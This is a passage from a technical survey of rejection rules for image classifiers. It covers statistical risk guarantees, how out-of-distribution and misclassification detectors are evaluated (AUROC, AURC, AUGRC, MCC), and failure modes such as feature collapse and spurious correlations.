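The guarantee is an average over all inputs, so the error rate among sets with a single label can be higher than α. Suppose α is 5% and a system acts only on single-label sets, which it gets for 600 of 1,000 inputs. All 50 permitted misses could fall among those 600, giving an error rate of 8.3%. If an input comes from an unknown class, no set can contain its correct label.

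A rejection rule can limit either the share of all inputs whose predictions are accepted but badly wrong, or the error rate among accepted predictions, called the selective risk. If the rule accepts half the inputs, a 5% limit on the first allows a selective risk of 10%. *Locus* (Barreto, de Castro and colleagues, 2026) gives a separate procedure for each. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the conformal approach to selective risk, which is harder to control because a stricter threshold can raise it by removing mostly correct predictions.

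### The ShiftGuard comparison

Gogulapati used a guarantee of this kind to test whether an embedding distance lets a system accept more predictions. The study used the CIFAR-10 network from the examples above, with 45,000 images for training, 2,000 for choosing the best version, and 1,000 each for computing class centres, fitting combined scores and calibration. None of these steps used the 10,000 test images.

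Gogulapati rescales each of the 512 embedding values using its mean and standard deviation among correctly classified images. The distance score is the root mean square difference between the rescaled values and the centre of the predicted class. It ignores correlations between values, so it is simpler than the Mahalanobis distance.

The study compares this distance with softmax confidence and with entropy, which is low when one class has nearly all the probability. It also tests two combinations of these scores: confidence with entropy, and all three together. Each combination uses logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the scores into an error probability.

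Each of the five scores had 21 candidate thresholds, tested with 250, 500 and 1,000 calibration images. This makes 315 rules, so the binomial bound for each used a δ of 0.05/315, or 0.016%. The table shows coverage on the test images for a risk limit of 5%. The last two columns are based on 1,000 calibration images.

| Score | 250 images | 500 images | 1,000 images | Test error rate | Correct lost per error removed |
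|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 70.8% | 80.4% | 84.8% | 2.1% | 1.9 |
| Entropy | 70.8% | 80.6% | 84.8% | 2.1% | 1.8 |
| Confidence and entropy | 70.8% | 80.6% | 84.8% | 2.1% | 1.8 |
| Distance | none passed | none passed | 62.0% | 1.6% | 5.3 |
| All three | none passed | 67.7% | 80.6% | 2.2% | 2.7 |

Distance did not help. The combination of all three rejected 422 more correct predictions than confidence alone and removed three fewer errors. The harm was greatest in the most trusted half of the predictions, where 8 errors remained with confidence alone, 34 with the combination and 48 with distance alone.

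A weaker score does particularly badly with little calibration data. With 315 rules, a threshold must accept at least 171 calibration images without an error to meet the 5% limit. Of the 250 images, a confidence threshold accepted 178 without an error, while thresholds on distance and the three-way combination could not meet the limit. The large correction for 315 rules also made the rules strict, so their test error rates were far below 5%. The study also tried a 10% limit, but the network already met it without rejecting anything. At that limit, with 1,000 calibration images, the confidence rule accepted 93.7% of the test images, the three-way combination 93.8% and distance alone 89.3%.

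Gogulapati suggests that logistic regression may be part of the problem. It is fitted to produce accurate probabilities rather than a good ranking, so noise in the distance can reorder predictions with nearly equal confidence. The study tested neither this explanation nor stronger distances. It relies on one dataset and one training run and, despite its name, includes no shifted data. It is good evidence against adding this simple distance to confidence on familiar images, but it does not show whether the distance would help with unfamiliar ones.

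### When deployment data differ from calibration data

All these guarantees assume that future inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration data. Suppose 90% of the calibration images are daytime scenes and 10% are night scenes. Suppose also that the rule accepts the same share of both, and that 1% of accepted daytime predictions and 6% of accepted night predictions are wrong. Its selective risk is then 1.5%. If 40% of the images seen in deployment are night scenes, the risk doubles to 3%, even though the network and the threshold are unchanged.

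Balaji measured this effect by applying thresholds from one set of reasoning problems to other sets. The error rate among accepted answers exceeded the target in 40 of 45 cases when the new problems were harder for the model, and in none of 27 cases when they were easier.

A designer can handle some changes in the data if they know what kind to expect. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) sets a separate error limit for each of two classes. These limits still hold if one class becomes more common, as long as the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same.

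Another remedy is to reweight the calibration data, as *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) does. In the example above, each night image would have a weight of 4 (40/10) and each daytime image a weight of 2/3 (60/90), which gives the correct risk of 3%. Large weights make the estimate depend on a few examples, so reweighting needs more calibration data. It also requires knowing or estimating how the distribution has changed, and it fails for inputs that have no counterpart in the calibration data, such as images of unknown classes. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) notes that existing methods of this kind mostly address systems that do not reject inputs.

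A more direct remedy is to label some of the new data. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) does this for a model that decides which power-grid failure scenarios can skip a full check. The method draws a random sample of the scenarios that arise in use, finds the correct answers, and tests thresholds on that sample from strictest to loosest. The guarantee then needs no assumption about how the data have changed, but it covers only the batch that was sampled, so the operator has to keep labeling new samples as conditions change.

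## How rejection rules are measured and compared

A guarantee limits the errors of one rule at one threshold. To choose between rules, researchers run them on the same inputs and count how often each makes the right decision. Which rule does best depends on which decisions they count as right. In most tests of embedding rules, researchers check whether the rule rejects unfamiliar inputs, but a user usually wants to know whether it rejects wrong labels.

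### Unfamiliar inputs or wrong labels

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues illustrate the difference with a CIFAR-10 network. They brightened photographs so strongly that the network mislabelled most of them, but it still labelled one photograph of a cat "cat". It also labelled an unaltered photograph of a frog "ship". The table adds an image of a house number, which is both unfamiliar and mislabelled.

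| Image | Network's label | Right decision in an OOD test | Right decision in an error test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very bright cat | cat | reject | accept |
| Ordinary frog | ship | accept | reject |
| House number | truck | reject | reject |

A rule that rejects the cat and the house number gets all three decisions right in the OOD test but only one right in the error test. A rule that rejects the frog and the house number gets one right in the OOD test and all three right in the error test.

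It is also unclear how bright an image must become before it counts as OOD. The network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the original images to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% as brightness increased, with no obvious cutoff. Guérin and colleagues argue that no cutoff is needed, because a test can check whether each label is right. They call this out-of-model-scope detection, where the model's scope is the set of inputs it labels correctly.

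They tested the argument on 54 combinations of network and unfamiliar images. Since they knew where each image came from, they could simulate a perfect OOD detector and count the wrong predictions it would reject. When the unfamiliar images showed new classes, the detector typically missed more than 7% of the errors, all on ordinary images. It missed a larger share when the images were blurred, brightened or manipulated to fool the network, and it also rejected many correct predictions.

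Even the 7% depends on how many unknown images the test contains. Suppose a network mislabels 630 of 10,000 known images. With 10,000 unknown images added to the test, a perfect OOD detector catches 10,000 of 10,630 errors, or 94%. With only 100 added, it catches 100 of 730, or 14%.

The choice of test also changed the ranking of six real monitors. For example, Henzinger and colleagues' box monitor caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out in the OOD test. For monitors that needed a threshold, Guérin and colleagues used the threshold that gave the highest F1, which a designer could not know in advance.

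Whether a rule targets OOD inputs or errors affects how it should be built, too. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), which also evaluates monitors by the errors they catch, points out that the training data often include images the network misclassifies. An OOD detector should accept these images, but an error detector should not learn from them. When Guérin and colleagues excluded them from the data used to build a simple box monitor, the share of errors it caught rose from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in precision.

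#### Replies to the argument

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* accepts that OOD detection is at best a rough proxy for error detection, and treats error detection as a refinement of OOD detection. Many detectors built for one task also work for the other, so the dispute is mainly about how to test them.

But a test limited to errors on known inputs can also mislead. Franc and colleagues built an artificial problem in which each input is a single number. The three known classes form bell curves centred on −1, 1 and 3. A quarter of all inputs are unknown, and these lie close to 3. Because every distribution is known, they could compute the best possible rule for each purpose. They then required each rule to accept at least 70% of known inputs and at most 20% of unknown ones.

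| Rule | AUROC, known against unknown | Error rate among accepted known inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Best at separating known from unknown | 88% | 15.7% |
| Best at finding misclassified known inputs | 76% | cannot meet the limits |
| Best combination | 88% | 13.3% |

The unknown inputs lie in the middle of the third class, where the classifier's confidence is fairly high, so the rule that best detects errors on known inputs accepts too many unknown ones. The rule that best separates known from unknown inputs rejects them but accepts more misclassified known inputs. Guérin and colleagues' test would reveal both failures because it counts every wrong label, but it weights all wrong labels equally, regardless of the harm they cause.

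*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) instead defines an input as within the model's scope if the network's internal representation contains the meaningful features on which its final step relies. Otherwise the system should discard the output, even if its confidence is high. Under this definition, an input can be out of scope even when the prediction is correct, so labels alone aren't enough to determine whether a rejection was justified.

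### What AUROC and FPR95 leave out

Suppose a system receives 1,000,000 inputs, of which 1,000 are unknown, and its rejection rule has an FPR95 of 20%. At the threshold that accepts 95% of known inputs, the rule rejects 800 of the unknown inputs. It also rejects 5% of the 999,000 known inputs, which is 49,950 false alarms. The table compares this with a test in which half the inputs are unknown. Franc and colleagues note that unknown inputs can make up more than half of a benchmark.

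| Unknown inputs per 1,000,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 800 | 49,950 | 1.6% |
| 500,000 | 400,000 | 25,000 | 94% |

FPR95 is 20% in both rows because, like AUROC, it doesn't depend on how many inputs are known or unknown. For at least half the alarms to be true in the first row, the rule could reject no more than about 0.08% of known inputs. FPR95 doesn't show how many unknown inputs the rule would still catch at that threshold. AUROC combines all thresholds, including many that no one would use because they would reject most known inputs.

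Some false alarms reject inputs that the network mislabeled. If the network mislabels 7% of known inputs and the rule rejects these at the same rate as other known inputs, about 3,500 of the 49,950 false alarms are of this kind. An OOD test still counts them as mistakes by the rule.

Johnsen, De Cauwer and colleagues raise a similar objection to tests of error detectors in *How to build trust in AI systems with misclassification detectors* (2025). AUROC does not tell an operator whether to trust a particular prediction, and the false alarm rate at a fixed recall does not show how many alarms are justified. They recommend setting a threshold on data the classifier was not trained on and reporting the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

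MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Here TP and FP are the numbers of justified and unjustified rejections, and TN and FN are the numbers of justified and unjustified acceptances. The MCC is 0.11 for the first row of the table and 0.76 for the second, so it reflects how rare the unknown inputs are. But it does not include the costs of errors and rejections, so the threshold with the highest MCC may differ from the one Chow's rule chooses.

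### Averages over the risk-coverage curve

Researchers can also summarise a whole risk-coverage curve in one number. The usual choice is the area under the curve (AURC), which is the selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage. A lower value is better. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that this average gives too much weight to a few confident errors. They replace selective risk with generalised risk:

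generalised risk = wrong accepted predictions / all predictions

The rule in the earlier example accepts 900 of 1,000 predictions, and 30 of the accepted predictions are wrong. Its selective risk is 30/900, or 3.3%, and its generalised risk is 30/1,000, or 3%. The difference is much larger at low coverage. If the rule accepts only one prediction and it is wrong, the selective risk is 100% but the generalised risk is 0.1%. The area under the generalised risk-coverage curve is called AUGRC.

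Suppose a network makes ten predictions, one of them wrong, and we accept them one at a time from most to least confident. If the wrong prediction is the ninth one accepted, selective risk is zero for the first eight steps, then 1/9 and 1/10, which averages 2.1% over the ten steps. Generalised risk is also zero for the first eight steps, then 1/10 for each of the last two, which averages 2%.

| Position of the error | AURC | AUGRC |
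|---|---|---|
| 1 (most confident) | 29.3% | 10% |
| 2 | 19.3% | 9% |
| 9 | 2.1% | 2% |
| 10 (least confident) | 1.0% | 1% |

Moving the error from first to second place improves AURC by 10 percentage points, but moving it from ninth to tenth improves AURC by only about 1 point. Either move improves AUGRC by exactly 1 point. A rule therefore gets a good AURC mainly by keeping errors out of its most confident predictions, and a good AUGRC by ranking errors low in general.

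For a large set of predictions, AUGRC depends only on the classifier's accuracy a and on how well the score ranks errors, measured by AUROC:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a · (1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

Gogulapati's network has an accuracy of 92.9%. Softmax confidence has an AUROC of 92%, which gives an AUGRC of about 0.8%. The distance to the class centre has an AUROC of 82%, which gives an AUGRC of 1.4%. A random score would give 3.5% and a perfect one 0.25%. The formula shows that improving either the accuracy or the ranking always improves AUGRC.

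AURC lacks this property. In one CIFAR-10 comparison, Traub and colleagues found that AURC gave a better score to the method with lower accuracy and poorer ranking. The better method had a few errors among its most confident predictions, on images that were ambiguous or mislabelled. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three of 13 scores on five of six datasets.

Neither average replaces the selective risk at the threshold a system will use. A hospital that accepts 90% of predictions does not benefit from low selective risk at 20% coverage. Traub and colleagues still recommend selective risk for a fixed threshold, and suggest averaging over only part of the curve when some coverage levels are irrelevant.

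### A comparison across two types of network

In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026) used both averages to compare about 20 scores and many of their variants. They trained a convolutional network (CNN) from scratch and fine-tuned a vision transformer pretrained on other images. Each learned four classification tasks: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with broader classes, and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

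They sorted the unknown images into near, mid and far groups by how much their CLIP embeddings differed from those of the known images. They also ran two separate tests. The first measured how well a score separated correct from wrong predictions on known images. The second, the out-of-distribution (OOD) test, compared unknown images only with known images that the network had classified correctly, so detecting misclassified known images did not improve a score's OOD result.

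AUGRC values on different datasets are hard to compare directly, so the statistical analysis uses ranks:

1. Rank the scores separately for each combination of dataset, training method and metric.
2. Use a Friedman test to check whether the average ranks differ by more than chance would explain.
3. If they do, compare every pair of scores with Conover's test, using Holm's correction to limit false findings from making so many comparisons.
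4. Report the best group of scores that the tests cannot tell apart, instead of a single winner.

The table explains the leading scores.

| Score | What it measures | Where it did best |
|---|---|---|
| MSR | Softmax confidence, under another name | Misclassified images, both networks |
| GEN | How widely the probability is spread over the classes | Misclassified images, both networks |
| Energy | The logarithm of the summed exponentials of the class scores | Near images, CNN |
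| MLS | The highest class score before softmax | Near images, CNN |
| NNGuide | Confidence multiplied by similarity to nearby training examples | Near, mid and far images, CNN |
| fDBD | Distance from the embedding to the boundaries between classes | Mid and far images, CNN |
| CTM | The angle between the embedding and a typical embedding of a class | Mid and far images, CNN |
| GradNorm | The size of the gradient when the network's output is compared with equal class probabilities | Near, mid and far images, transformer |
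| KPCA error | What is lost when the embedding is reduced to the main, possibly curved, patterns in the training data | Near, mid and far images, transformer |

Scores based on class probabilities did best on misclassified images with both networks. On the CNN, scores based on positions in the embedding space became the best as the unknown images became less similar to the known ones. This advantage did not hold on the transformer, where CTM in particular contributed less.

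Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier attribute the difference to neural collapse, a pattern that can appear late in training. The embeddings of each class gather around their centre, the centres spread out evenly, and each class's weight vector lines up with its centre. The CNN trained on Tiny ImageNet came close to this pattern. The embeddings of known images then point almost exactly towards a class centre, and those of unknown images fall into the gaps between centres, which CTM and NNGuide can detect. The transformer kept more of the structure from its earlier training, so its class centres described the data less well.

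The explanation is plausible, but the two networks differed in both architecture and earlier training, so the study can't show which matters more. The transformer's earlier training may also have included some of the supposedly unknown categories. All the tests used everyday images, so the results may not carry over to other fields. In OpenMIBOOD, a benchmark of 14 medical datasets that Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier discuss, scores based on embeddings did better than probabilities in most OOD tests.

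The study also tested Monte Carlo dropout with 50 runs per image. For misclassified images, the best AUGRC with dropout was 16% worse than without it on CIFAR-10 but 6% better on Tiny ImageNet. A designer would have to decide whether that improvement justifies 50 times as many runs.

### Which layer reveals a misclassified input

The SafetyCage detectors look only for misclassified inputs from known classes. The original version, from Johnsen and Remonato's *SafetyCage* (2024), computes a Mahalanobis distance from the input's neuron values before ReLU to the centre of the predicted class. It converts the distance into a p-value, the probability that a correctly classified input would lie at least as far away, and rejects the prediction if the p-value is too small.

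On an MNIST network with 196 errors in 10,000 predictions, SafetyCage caught 117 errors and rejected 526 correct predictions, or 4.5 for each error caught. Its Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) was 0.31. Johnsen and Remonato had to set the p-value threshold at 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹ to get this result. At that threshold, the rule would reject about one correct prediction in 43 billion if the neuron values were Gaussian, but it rejected one in 19. On a CIFAR-10 network with 49% accuracy, SafetyCage did no better than guessing because the embeddings of right and wrong predictions overlapped.

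A later version, *SPARDACUS SafetyCage* (Johnsen, Remonato and colleagues, 2025), also learns from wrong predictions. For each class, it looks for the direction in each layer that best separates right from wrong predictions. The method can use any layer, but the output layer was the most useful for catching misclassifications. Adding earlier layers did not necessarily help. This agrees with the strong results of softmax confidence, which is also computed from the output layer.

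In an ImageNet benchmark, *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with methods designed to estimate uncertainty and found a similar split between the two test questions. The ordinary network was highly competitive at rejecting wrong predictions on known images, but several methods clearly beat it at detecting far OOD images. These included a deep ensemble, which combines the outputs of several separately trained networks. Evidential methods, which train one network to estimate how much evidence supports each class, were among the worst at both tasks. The benchmark shows that the choice of test question also matters for uncertainty methods other than embedding distances, which were not its focus.

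### Combining confidence with an embedding score

Franc and colleagues' formula combines misclassification risk with unfamiliarity, so a practical rule could use both confidence and an embedding score. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) accept a prediction only if its confidence and a second score each pass a separate threshold. They mixed known and unknown images and counted every accepted unknown image as an error. The table shows the AURC.

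| Second score | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 36.8% | 24.1% | 9.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 20.2% | 35.5% | 22.6% | 7.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 19.7% | 33.5% | 22.9% | 7.9% |
| ViM | 19.8% | 32.1% | 23.2% | 8.2% |

The columns can't be compared with each other because the risk also depends on how many unknown images each set contains. Within each dataset, the second score helped more with far images than with near ones. On ImageNet, the Mahalanobis distance lowered the average risk by 21% for far images and 6% for near ones.

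These figures overstate the benefit because, at each level of coverage, Li and colleagues report the lowest risk that any pair of thresholds achieves on the test images. The second threshold can always be set so loosely that it rejects nothing, so by this measure the combination can never do worse than confidence alone. At the best single pair of thresholds, adding the Mahalanobis distance on ImageNet with far images raised F1 only from 79.05% to 79.26%. F1 combines the share of accepted predictions that are right with the share of known images that the system accepts and labels correctly.

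Franc and colleagues instead add the two scores, choosing the weight separately for each requirement. On CIFAR-10, adding a nearest-neighbour distance to confidence gave an AUROC as high as that of the distance alone and kept confidence's advantage on misclassified images. But when the rule had to accept 80% of known images, the error rate among accepted images fell only from 0.68% to 0.65%, or about two fewer errors in 8,000 images. They chose the weights on the same data they used to report the results.

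#### Tuning on the test's own unknown images

Li and colleagues measured how much such tuning inflates results. They trained a network on CIFAR-100 and combined confidence with ReAct, which caps unusually large embedding values before computing the class scores. They first chose the thresholds using CIFAR-10 images as the unknown inputs, then tested them with MNIST digits instead. For comparison, they also chose thresholds on the test set.

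| Rule | F1, thresholds chosen on other unknown images | F1, thresholds chosen on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence alone | 24.4% | 27.2% |
| ReAct alone | 24.9% | 30.3% |
| Both | 26.0% | 31.9% |

Choosing the thresholds on the test set raised the combined rule's F1 by 5.9 points. With thresholds chosen in advance, adding ReAct to confidence raised F1 by only 1.6 points. Tuning on the test set increased this apparent gain to 4.7 points, because the tuned thresholds suited the digits. The confidence threshold fell from 0.93 to 0.37 once the digits were available for tuning.

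The combination still ranked first when thresholds were chosen in advance, so some of its benefit is real. How much it helps depends on which unknown inputs the classifier receives. For known inputs alone, the results of ShiftGuard and of Shin and Kim give weaker support for combining scores.

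## Errors that embedding rules fail to catch

A rejection rule can only use information that the embedding contains. Training a classifier does little to preserve information beyond what is needed to separate the known classes, so the embedding may lack whatever would mark an input as unfamiliar. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier trained on cats and dogs may therefore confidently label an aeroplane as a cat or a dog.

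In one experiment, a network trained on only three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks) was shown dogs. Telling cats from vehicles does not require the features that distinguish cats from dogs, and the embeddings of cats and dogs overlapped heavily. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance.

A rule can also fail when the embedding retains the information needed to reject an input but the rule gives it too little weight. To separate this problem from missing information, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on embeddings of both known and unknown images, although a real rule would not have the unknown images to train on. This classifier still made errors on the harder image sets, and they treat those errors as unavoidable for any embedding rule, though a non-linear classifier might avoid some of them. They also restricted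 the Mahalanobis distance to the directions that best revealed a particular set of unknown images. This raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but directions chosen for one set worked worse on others, so a designer can't choose the right directions without knowing what the unknown inputs will look like.

### Feature collapse

In feature collapse, a network maps unfamiliar inputs to the same embeddings as familiar ones. Suppose each input consists of two numbers, with class A centred on (−2, 0) and class B on (2, 0). The first number is enough to separate the classes, so the network might use it as the embedding and discard the second. A new input at (2, 9) then gets the embedding 2, the centre of class B in the embedding space, although the input is 9 away from (2, 0). Rules based on centre distances, neighbour distances or activation ranges all accept it.

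van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, produced this effect in a trained network. The known classes were two round clusters of points in a plane. The network squeezed the plane almost into a line, and a point from an unrelated area landed on top of one of the classes.

*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes a check for collapse that compares the estimated densities of known and unknown embeddings. If the densities do not overlap, there is no collapse. But overlap does not prove collapse, because two embeddings can be equally far from a class centre in different directions.

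### Networks trained on a single domain

Collapse is a particular risk when all the training images are of one kind. Knowing that an image is an X-ray would help a rule reject a holiday photograph, but it does not help the network choose between diseases. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, model training as minimising

L = I(x; z) − β · I(z; y)

where x is the input, z the embedding, y the class, and β a positive weight. I is mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. The formula penalises storing information about the input and rewards information about the class. Yang and colleagues proved that if the features marking the domain are independent of those marking the class, the best embedding contains no domain information at all. Real training only approximates this ideal, and they accept that full compression may not occur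 in practice.

#### Why the distances barely differ

The same group's *Beyond the Class Subspace* explains the failure geometrically. The centres of C classes differ from one another in at most C − 1 directions, which form the class subspace. The analysis assumes that known and unknown embeddings both have little length outside this subspace, with a mean square of at most τ². It also assumes that inside the subspace, unknown embeddings lie within about ε of known ones. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance between two embeddings z and z′ is

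‖z − z′‖² = ‖P(z − z′)‖² + ‖Q(z − z′)‖²

where P keeps the part inside the subspace and Q the part outside. The last term averages at most 4τ². If τ and ε are both small, an unknown input is therefore about as far from its neighbours as a known input is.

The theorem in *Beyond the Class Subspace* limits the average gap between known and unknown neighbour distances to ε + 4τ². The proof supports the 4τ² term for squared distances, but only a term proportional to τ for the distances themselves. With either term, the gap disappears as τ and ε approach zero. Detection can still succeed when the gap is small, because a rule can rank the inputs correctly if the known distances vary even less. The paper presents the result as a diagnosis, not a sharp guarantee.

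The Mahalanobis distance may not recover the lost signal. It gives more weight to directions with little variation, but a small constant λ, added to make the covariance matrix invertible, caps that weight at 1/λ.

The assumptions fit many of the networks tested. The study used eight datasets, including satellite images, tissue samples and photographs of food. Each embedding had 2,048 values, but on six of the datasets the embeddings effectively varied along only about as many directions as there were classes.

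#### Learning from a teacher

The proposed remedy uses a second network as a teacher during training. The teacher is DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels on a wide range of images:

1. Compute the teacher's embedding of each training image.
2. Remove the directions that separate the class averages, leaving mostly information about style and image type.
3. Train the classifier to predict both the class and the direction of this remainder.
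4. Discard the teacher and the part of the classifier that predicted the remainder.

The finished classifier therefore runs as fast as before. The table shows the share of known images each rule must reject to catch 95% of the unknown ones, averaged over the eight datasets.

| Training and rule | Unknown images from other domains | Unknown classes from the same domain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, softmax confidence | 51.3% | 73.0% |
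| Ordinary, Mahalanobis distance | 25.6% | 70.1% |
| With teacher, softmax confidence | 42.2% | 66.7% |
| With teacher, Mahalanobis distance | 13.9% | 59.1% |
| Teacher's own embeddings, Mahalanobis distance | 1.1% | 81.2% |

Teacher guidance nearly halved the number of known images the rule rejected when the unknown images came from other domains. To catch new classes within the same domain, the rule would still have to reject 59% of known images, which is too many for most systems. The teacher's embeddings are almost perfect for detecting images from other domains, but they are worse than the classifier's for detecting new classes within the same domain.

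The remedy did not change accuracy much on most datasets, but it lowered accuracy on yoga poses by 4.1 percentage points. It also helped less when the classifier was itself a fine-tuned DINOv2. In that case, the loss for other domains fell only from 22.3% to 21.5%.

### Training terms that tighten the classes

Ray used CenterLoss, a training term that pulls embeddings towards their class centre. The detector was built on a CIFAR-10 network and used embeddings from an early layer, which responds more to texture, and from the last layer, which responds more to object type. The table shows the AUROC for three kinds of unknown image.

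| Version | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Noise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, no CenterLoss | 93.7% | 90.8% | 100.0% | 94.8% |
| Two layers, with CenterLoss | 91.6% | 89.6% | 99.8% | 93.7% |
| Last layer only | 89.9% | 89.7% | 98.6% | 92.7% |

CenterLoss raised classification accuracy from 93.1% to 93.4% but made detection slightly worse. Ray suggests that overly tight clusters distort the covariance matrix and make it harder to detect inputs that fall between classes.

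The evidence is weak because each row comes from a single training run. Across five runs with CenterLoss, the average AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.85 percentage points, so a difference of 1.2 points between two runs could easily be due to chance. The detector also combined the distance with other scores using a small network trained partly on house numbers, so house numbers were not fully unfamiliar to the detector.

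*Beyond the Class Subspace* found a larger effect with contrastive training, which also pulls images of the same class together. With the Mahalanobis distance, this training raised the share of known images lost from 25.6% to 32.0% for other domains and from 70.1% to 80.8% for new classes in the same domain. With nearest neighbours, it lowered the same-domain loss from 70.3% to 64.7%. It also clearly helped Sun and colleagues' neighbour rule on ImageNet, whose classes are far more varied. The effect of contrastive training therefore seems to depend on both the data and the rule.

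### Spurious correlations inside the embedding

An embedding can also keep the wrong information. Suppose nearly all the camels in the training images stand on sand and nearly all the cows on grass, so the network learns to recognise camels largely by the sand. The embedding of a cow on sand may then be close to the camel centre, with camels as its nearest neighbours and all its neuron values in the camel range. If it is, every rule that checks whether the embedding is typical accepts the label "camel". The same rules may reject a correctly labelled camel on grass because its embedding is untypical. A check that uses other information, such as a second network, could still catch the misclassified cow.

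*On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Ming, Yin and Li, 2021) measured this effect with a network that tells waterbirds from landbirds. In training, 70% of the waterbirds appeared against water and 70% of the landbirds against land. The table shows the FPR95 for water and land scenes without birds, and for unrelated images such as house numbers.

| Rule | Scenes without birds | Unrelated images |
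|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 74.7% | 47.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 69.4% | 0.8% |
| Correlations between neuron values | 58.3% | 0.7% |

The two embedding rules rejected almost all the unrelated images but accepted most of the empty scenes. The network labelled 94% of the empty water scenes "waterbird".

Ming and colleagues also varied the strength of the correlation and tested a score computed from the network's outputs. When the share of birds on their usual background rose from 50% to 90%, the FPR95 for empty scenes rose from 60% to 74%. At 50%, the background carries no information about the class, so familiar backgrounds caused errors even without a spurious correlation. The increase to 74% is uncertain because results varied by about 12 percentage points between training runs. For one set of unrelated scenes, the increase was much larger, from 20% to 57%.

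Storing several prototypes per class can reduce the problem. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that a class centre lies closest to the most common background. Its method assigns each training image to the nearest class centre and adds a prototype for each group of images assigned to the wrong class. It then regroups the images of each class around that class's prototypes and recomputes the averages. Camels on grass can then have their own prototype, which allows a stricter threshold without rejecting them. Averaged over several datasets with spurious correlations, the method improved AUROC by 4.7% and FPR95 by 9.3% over the next-best method. It can only create such a prototype if the training set includes images that break the correlation, such as camels on grass.

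### Finding spurious features by inspection

People can identify some of these cues by looking at what activates a neuron. In *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) took each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and selected the five embedding values that best predicted it. Five workers then looked at the images that activated each value most strongly, with the relevant regions highlighted, and judged whether the feature was part of the object (a core feature), a separate object, or background.

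The workers judged 630 of the 5,000 class-feature pairs to be spurious. These pairs affected 357 classes, and in 15 of those classes all five features were spurious. One neuron appeared to respond to mountains, which are a core feature of "volcano" but a spurious one for "marmot". Removing the neuron altogether would therefore harm some classes while helping others.

A spurious feature doesn't always cause errors, because the network may also need to see the object. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) therefore looked for features that can trigger a label on their own. They multiplied each embedding value by its class weight and found the main patterns of variation within each class. A person inspected ten patterns per class, which took about 13 hours for all of ImageNet. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features remained, in 233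 classes.

About 15% of the hummingbird training images show a bird feeder. The researchers collected photographs of feeders without hummingbirds, and four ImageNet networks labelled them "hummingbird", even when bees were sitting on the feeder.

The patterns' contributions add up to the class score, apart from a constant, so a designer can remove the harmful ones without retraining. If αₗ is the contribution of pattern l to the score zₖ of class k, the corrected score is

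zₖ′ = zₖ − Σₗ max(αₗ, 0)

where the sum covers the patterns marked as spurious. This made the networks less dependent on the spurious features, with a negligible effect on test accuracy. Inspection can only reveal features that the network uses, however. If training has discarded the difference between cats and dogs, a reviewer has no neuron to inspect.

### Remedies and their costs

#### Preserving distances during training

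One way to prevent collapse is to require that the network neither shrink nor stretch distances too much. For any two inputs x and x′, the embeddings must satisfy

a · ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ b · ‖x − x′‖

with a greater than zero. In the two-number example, the new object would have to stay at least 9a away from the centre of class B. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) argues that sensitivity to distance is necessary for the best uncertainty estimates in the worst case.

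Designers can approximate the constraint in several ways. A penalty on the network's gradients is easy to add but slows training and doesn't guarantee that the constraint holds. Reversible layers can guarantee it but need much more memory. van Amersfoort and colleagues instead limit how much each layer can stretch its input, and use residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. With this constraint, one method's AUROC for house numbers rose from 49.8% to 95.9%, and another's rose from 87.6% to 95.8%. The constrained versions also used a different architecture, so the constraint may not explain the whole improvement.

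Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) found in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* that the uncertainty estimates from such methods did not reliably track errors when the images changed. For some techniques, a stronger constraint had little connection with better detection. It is also hard to choose a useful distance between images, because two images can differ in many pixels but show the same object.

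#### Using earlier layers or another network

Earlier layers may retain information that the last layer has lost, but using them requires more storage. It can also make unknown images that resemble known ones harder to detect, as Yahiaoui and colleagues found with activation ranges.

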